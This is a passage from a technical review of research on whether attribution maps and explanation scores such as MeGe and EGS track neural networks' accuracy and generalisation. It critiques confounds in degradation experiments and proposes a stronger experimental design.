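The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the picture. This seems to conflict with the worse stability scores in the last column, but those scores may partly reflect steadier outputs, because adversarial training deliberately makes outputs less sensitive to the input. If a map changes by 10% in both networks, while the output changes by 0.5 in the ordinary network and 0.2 in the adversarially trained one, the ratio of map change to output change rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the maps are equally steady.

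People preferred the maps of the less accurate networks. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. Their average trust in the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, which were about 10 points less accurate. Adding a layer that smooths the network's internal maps raised trust slightly, to 3.14, with almost no change in accuracy. The students didn't know which network produced which map, so their trust must have depended on how the maps looked.

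Adversarially trained networks, like the 1-Lipschitz networks that Fel and colleagues tested, respond more smoothly to changes in the input. Smoothness can evidently improve gradient maps while accuracy stays the same or falls.

### How much depends on the measure of quality

Nourelahi and colleagues scored the same maps on all four measures. The two localisation measures had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only −0.10 to 0.18 with Insertion and Deletion. Two studies of the same networks could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different measures.

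But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Jia and colleagues and Nourelahi and colleagues both compared maps with human annotations, and only the first group found a link with accuracy. The choice of networks probably matters too. Jia and colleagues trained all seven of their networks in the same way, whereas Nourelahi and colleagues included adversarially trained networks, which have low accuracy but clean gradient maps. AlexNet had the worst localisation among the architectures in both studies.

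As Petsiuk and colleagues argued using the example of cars and roads, an accurate map scores lower against human annotations if the network relies on the background. Annotations are therefore useful for detecting bad rules, and there is reason to expect some correlation between these scores and the network's accuracy. But a network that relies on backgrounds can still be accurate on test pictures with the same kinds of background as the training pictures.

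Artificial data have a similar limitation, because the researchers know which motifs determine the label but not which ones the network uses. In the DNA task, a network might classify most sequences correctly while ignoring one of the core motifs, and a faithful map would score lower for leaving that motif out. Results on simple artificial data also may not hold for realistic data. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* reports that a method based on Grad-CAM did well on a simpler DNA data set but badly on a more realistic one.

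"Stability" also covers several properties. Woerl and colleagues compared different networks on the same picture, as MeGe does. Bhusal and colleagues compared slightly different versions of a picture in the same network. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues looked for patterns that recur in one network's maps of many sequences. Their consistency scores broadly followed the map scores on artificial data, but among 26 networks trained on real DNA data, the most accurate didn't have the most consistent maps.

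Applying several measures to the same networks would help. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, do this for networks that predict people's height from their genes. They add artificial genetic variants with known effects to the data, then separately measure how many of these variants the attributions find, how precise the attributions are, and how stable.

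### Do better explanations lead to better generalisation?

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use explanations to train new networks and measure whether those networks generalise better, rather than asking whether accurate networks have better explanations. They call their measure the Explanation Generalization Score (EGS). Graph neural networks take a set of connected nodes as input, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them.

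An explanation method first selects the nodes that seem to matter. A new network then trains with a penalty for relying on the others:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (Σ ∂ log p_c / ∂v)².

The outer sum is over the nodes v that the method left out, the inner sum is over the classes c, and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The network still receives the whole graph, and the penalty only discourages it from using the unselected part, although Zhang, Betala and Agarwal describe this as learning only from the selected part.

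They then test the network on data that differ systematically from its training data. For example, they might train it on the lightest quarter of the molecules and test it on heavier ones. EGS is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the penalty. If balanced accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, EGS is 4/80, or 5%.

The study used 11,200 networks, two artificial data sets and two sets of real molecules. With the correct nodes selected, EGS was positive in all 32 main comparisons, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. However, each figure is the best result from three shifted test sets. If the penalty had no real effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the best of them would still be positive seven times out of eight, or in about 28 of the 32 comparisons. The larger gains are therefore better evidence of a real effect than the fact that all 32 figures are positive.

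Eight explanation methods did worse than the correct answer. On one of the molecule data sets, most of them improved generalisation somewhat, but gradient times input made it worse in two of the four cases shown. On artificial graphs containing triangles, many methods scored exactly zero because the next processing step reduced their explanations to a chain of three nodes. That chain matched every node in the graph, which left nothing to penalise.

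The results with correct nodes suggest that relying on the right parts of the input can improve generalisation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed what the networks relied on. But EGS doesn't measure fidelity. If the original network had learned a bad rule, a method that described the rule accurately would steer the new network towards it and get a low score.

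### Separating accuracy from its causes

Comparisons between existing networks can't show whether accuracy itself affects explanations. DenseNet and AlexNet differ in depth, width and much else, and any of these differences could change both accuracy and map quality. Adversarial training changes smoothness and confidence along with accuracy. A design choice can also change the maps without affecting accuracy, as the exponential function did in the DNA networks.

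Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, avoided some of these problems by using a collection of 30,000 small classifiers with the same three-layer architecture and random seed. The networks differ only in their training settings, such as the activation function and the way the starting weights are chosen. The collection's creators drew these settings at random. Karimi and colleagues measured how strongly each setting affected the networks' predictions and the maps produced by the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

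They argue that a training setting should influence a map mainly by changing the prediction. Predictions influenced the maps less in the best-performing networks than in weaker ones, the opposite of what one might expect if explanations improved with accuracy. But accurate networks agree on most pictures, so their predictions vary less and can account for less of the variation in their maps. And a map should reflect more than the prediction, because two networks can give the same answer for different reasons.

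Researchers could train a similar collection of networks on data with planted patterns and measure each network's test accuracy and map score. They could then check whether the two rise together among networks with the same settings but different random seeds. Accuracy would still be a result of training rather than something the researchers had set.

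## What degradation changes besides generalisation

An experimenter who damages networks on purpose directly controls only the amount of damage, meaning the share of wrong labels, noisy weights or missing examples. The damage changes generalisation, but it also changes other things that can alter explanations. Choosing how much damage each network gets therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem with comparing existing networks. Researchers who test other predictors of generalisation face the same difficulty, and their methods could be used to design a better experiment.

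### The dose is not the generalisation gap

Here are invented figures for a group of networks with noise added to their weights:

| Weight noise | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | MeGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 86% | 14 | 0.70 |
| mild | 82% | 74% | 8 | 0.62 |
| strong | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.51 |

MeGe falls as test accuracy falls, but it also falls as the generalisation gap narrows. Anyone who judged generalisation by the gap would conclude that explanations get worse as generalisation improves.

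With label noise, the gap between training and test accuracy depends on which training labels count as correct. Suppose a network perfectly fits a training set with 30% wrong labels and gets 65% of the test pictures right. Its training accuracy is 100% against the labels it was given but 70% against the true ones, so the gap is either 35 points or 5. The gap also depends on which held-out data is used. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels for their bird-and-dog classifier, the gap was 1.5 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set.

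Test accuracy puts the networks in the table in the right order, but Fel and colleagues don't report it for the damaged networks.

### Separate noise pulls explanations apart

Fel and colleagues don't say whether the five networks in a condition received the same weight noise or different noise. If it was different, the networks' maps could become less similar even where accuracy stayed the same. For example, a linear classifier might be used on pictures whose corner pixels are always black, encoded as zero. Noise in the weights for those pixels can't affect any prediction, because the weights multiply zeros, but it changes the gradient there. Two copies that differ only in this noise would have identical accuracy but different saliency maps.

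Noise from degradation can greatly change the correlation between two networks' maps. Suppose each map is the sum of a shared pattern with variance 1 and an individual variation from training with variance 0.25. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, or 1/1.25 = 0.80. If degradation adds independent noise with variance 1 to each map, the correlation falls to 1/2.25 = 0.44. If it adds the same noise to both maps, the correlation rises to 2/2.25 = 0.89, so the damaged networks look more consistent than the intact ones.

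An experimenter should therefore try both kinds of noise. Applying the same noise to every network is harder when the networks are deep, because networks trained from different starting weights don't use the same unit for the same purpose. Giving all five networks the same starting weights would help.

Undamaged networks also differ by chance, so one could argue that only the increase over that baseline matters, but the baseline can be high. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, dropout rates or training data order. For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If the classifier is right a share M of the time, the pair's consistency is 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|, which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

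For four MNIST networks that differed only in their seed, M was between 0.973 and 0.979, so consistency was about 5%. Networks of this type were at least 98% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied between seeds. Consistency averaged about 33% over all the neural networks, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training involves less randomness. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because the classifier could tell two networks' maps apart using one pixel that always scores slightly higher in one network's maps, a difference no person would notice.

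### The scored pictures change with the damage

As accuracy falls, MeGe has fewer pictures that both networks get right, and those left are the easy ones. The drop is faster if the networks make different mistakes. Two networks with 90% accuracy are both right on 80% to 90% of pictures, and two with 50% accuracy are both right on 0% to 50%.

This selection may explain an odd Fashion-MNIST result in the preprint's appendix. With 0%, 5%, 10% and 30% wrong labels, the MeGe of saliency maps was 0.304, 0.247, 0.226 and 0.278. SmoothGrad's score also fell and then rose. If more memorisation only made explanations less stable, the score should have been lowest with 30% wrong labels. But Fel and colleagues don't report how many pictures each score is based on, so selection is only one possible cause.

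Scoring only pictures that the networks classify correctly at every dose would avoid this, but the explanations of those pictures may be the last to deteriorate, which would make the test less sensitive. It would also help to compare maps for the true class on all pictures, which is possible because attribution methods can explain the score of any class, not just the predicted one.

### Label noise changes more than memorisation

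Label noise also affects a network's confidence. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the network doesn't memorise them, it should give the true class a probability of about 70% rather than nearly 100%. In a network with two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log odds. That factor is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a network that is 70% confident could have gradients about 21 times as large as one that is 99% confident, even if both used the same pixels in the same way.

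Rank correlation deals with much of this, because multiplying every score in a map by 21 doesn't change their order. The same applies if wrong labels lead to larger weights in the last layer. But integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path, and a change in confidence alters how much each part of the path contributes, which can change the order of the scores. Explaining the log odds instead of the probability avoids this problem.

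Training time is harder to rule out. A network needs more training steps to fit wrong labels, and Ye and Farnia's bound on the instability of gradient maps rises with the number of steps, so maps might become less stable with longer training even if all the labels were correct. Training a control network on correct labels for the same number of steps would show how much stability is lost to longer training alone.

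Noisy data can also make trained networks differ more from one another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Semenova and colleagues that noise tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, the set of models that do almost equally well on a task. A larger set makes it more likely that five training runs will produce different models.

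### Failures that this damage doesn't imitate

Many networks fail because they rely on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but not elsewhere. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia classifiers that had learned to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, for example from a metal token that radiologists had placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifiers reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.773, but they didn't generalise to other hospitals.

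Suppose 90% of hospital A's X-rays and 10% of hospital B's show pneumonia, and each hospital uses its own token. A network that uses only the token is right 90% of the time on new X-rays from these hospitals. At a third hospital, with no token and pneumonia in half the X-rays, it is right 50% of the time. All five folds contain both tokens, so all five networks can learn the same shortcut, and their explanations can highlight the same spot. MeGe would then be close to 1. ReCo would have almost no disagreements between networks to use, because the networks would make the same mistakes.

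Fel and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed the scores for data from the same source as the training set, and that ordinary test accuracy has the same limitation. A person looking at the maps might also notice the token, but a researcher who saw only the high score would be falsely reassured.

To cover this case, experimenters could plant a cue in the training pictures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) simulates classifiers that seem superhuman because they exploit artefacts such as a watermark, blurring or a shift in hue, then measures how much of the attribution falls on the altered region. Varying the share of training pictures with the cue would degrade the model by degrees. Accuracy would stay high on pictures with the cue but fall on those without it, and researchers could check which of these accuracies MeGe follows.

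### How Jiang and colleagues compare networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 quantities that might predict a network's generalisation gap, such as the size of its weights. The team trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three possible values each. The settings included depth, width and learning rate. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

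The researchers trained each network until its training loss reached 0.01, and discarded the few that never did. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test error. When all networks fit their training data perfectly, this gap equals the test error, so researchers can use either measure.

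Jiang and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares networks in pairs. Applied to explanations, a pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher test accuracy also has the higher explanation score, and −1 if it has the lower one. The average over all pairs is τ. It can be misleading when the networks differ in several ways, as in this invented example:

| Architecture | Share of data | Test accuracy | Explanation score |
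|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 0.70 |
| A | 50% | 88% | 0.71 |
| A | 25% | 86% | 0.72 |
| B | 100% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 78% | 0.51 |
| B | 25% | 76% | 0.52 |

The nine pairs with different architectures each count as +1 and the six with the same architecture each count as −1, so τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. This suggests a weak positive link, although the score rises whenever losing data lowers accuracy.

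To solve this, Jiang and colleagues calculate τ only among networks that differ in a single setting, then average the results for each setting. In the example, this gives −1 for the amount of data and 1 for the architecture. The overall average is 0, and the separate values show where the score fails. They also describe a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would get 0.362 with all pairs pooled but only 0.11 with their method.

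They also warn against creating variety among networks by training them on different shares of random labels, because the conclusions may not apply to networks trained normally. Zhou and colleagues used this method with their interaction measure, and Fel and colleagues used it with MeGe.

### The published MeGe scores, one damage at a time

Nobody can fully apply this method to the scores in the preprint's appendix without test accuracies, but we can use dose in place of accuracy. Each entry in the table below averages four values of τ, one per data set, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means that MeGe fell with every increase in dose, and −1 would mean that it always rose.

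| Explanation method | Reduced data | Weight corruption | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Saliency | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Grad-CAM's score fell at every step, with every kind of damage and on every data set. The other methods' scores tracked weight corruption and label noise well but barely changed with reduced data. However, τ ignores the size of each change, and some changes were as small as 0.002, so some of the orderings may be due to chance.

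### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue that even Jiang and colleagues' averages hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as networks with two and three layers, using ten random seeds for each setting. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 remained.

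For each comparison, they calculated how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. Each of the 24 measures got the direction wrong with every combination of seeds in at least one comparison. Most did well when only the size of the training set changed, which makes MeGe's weak response to reduced data more surprising. But if accuracy hardly fell in those runs, the filter would have removed them.

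Later studies also found measures that work in one setting and fail in another. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report that small changes to training can greatly alter many measures while barely affecting the network's performance. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tests sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Sharpness was one of the best predictors in Jiang and colleagues' study. But in a small GPT-2 language model trained with AdamW, a common training algorithm, it had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, where researchers expected a positive one.

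The work closest to MeGe in this literature compares networks' outputs instead of their explanations. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) finds that disagreement between trained networks correlates well with test error. Disagreement correlates better with the generalisation gap as networks with high training loss are left out. An explanation score should have to predict accuracy better than disagreement does, because disagreement takes much less compute to calculate.

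### A stronger design

A better experiment would use damage to produce varied networks, then compare their explanations with their measured test accuracy. For example, two architectures, four training-set sizes and four levels of label noise make 32 settings. Using five folds and ten seeds for each setting gives 1,600 networks, far fewer than Jiang and colleagues trained.

All the networks should reach the same training loss. A network trained on noisy labels has to memorise the wrong ones to reach it, so the experimenters should also save a copy of each such network before it does. This is possible because networks tend to learn the correct labels first. The two copies have trained on the same data, but only the later one has memorised the errors. The later copy has also trained for longer, and copies saved at the same two points from a network trained on correct labels would show how much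 of the difference comes from that.

Weight corruption needs a separate analysis because it lowers training accuracy. The experimenters could scale the noise to the weights in each layer and choose noise levels that lower test accuracy by 2, 5, 10 and 20 points. At each level, they could make several random draws, some shared between networks and some separate, to measure how much of the change in MeGe comes from the noise itself.

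The analysis should score a fixed set of pictures, calculate τ within groups that differ in one factor, and report the worst result as well as the average. Its target should be realistic, because an explanation score well below 1 could still be useful. Jiang and colleagues tested a predictor made from each network's true generalisation gap plus random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It scored only 0.714 with all pairs pooled and 0.487 with their method.

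### Controls in studies of explanations

Apicella and colleagues applied parts of this design to undamaged networks. They trained 100 networks for each setting and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout. They kept networks with nearly equal accuracy and compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the least agreement about which features were most important. On images, the three sources had more similar effects. These results give an idea of how much explanations vary among similarly accurate networks.

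*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) applies a similar control to text. It fine-tunes CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts with different seeds, then compares explanations only among models whose accuracies are statistically indistinguishable.

Explanation methods such as SmoothGrad, RISE and SHAP can add randomness of their own because they rely on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this randomness from the model's by changing one seed while keeping the other fixed. The model generally caused more of the disagreement on small data sets and the explanation method caused more on large ones, so a study that reduces the data should measure both.

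In a 2023 study that Apicella and colleagues also cite, Poiret and colleagues came closer to a degradation experiment by varying the size of the data set. They found that explanations tended to agree more with more data, even though they compared only networks that performed about equally well at each size. But as of December 2026, no study of explanations seems to have combined graded damage, matched training loss and measured test accuracy.
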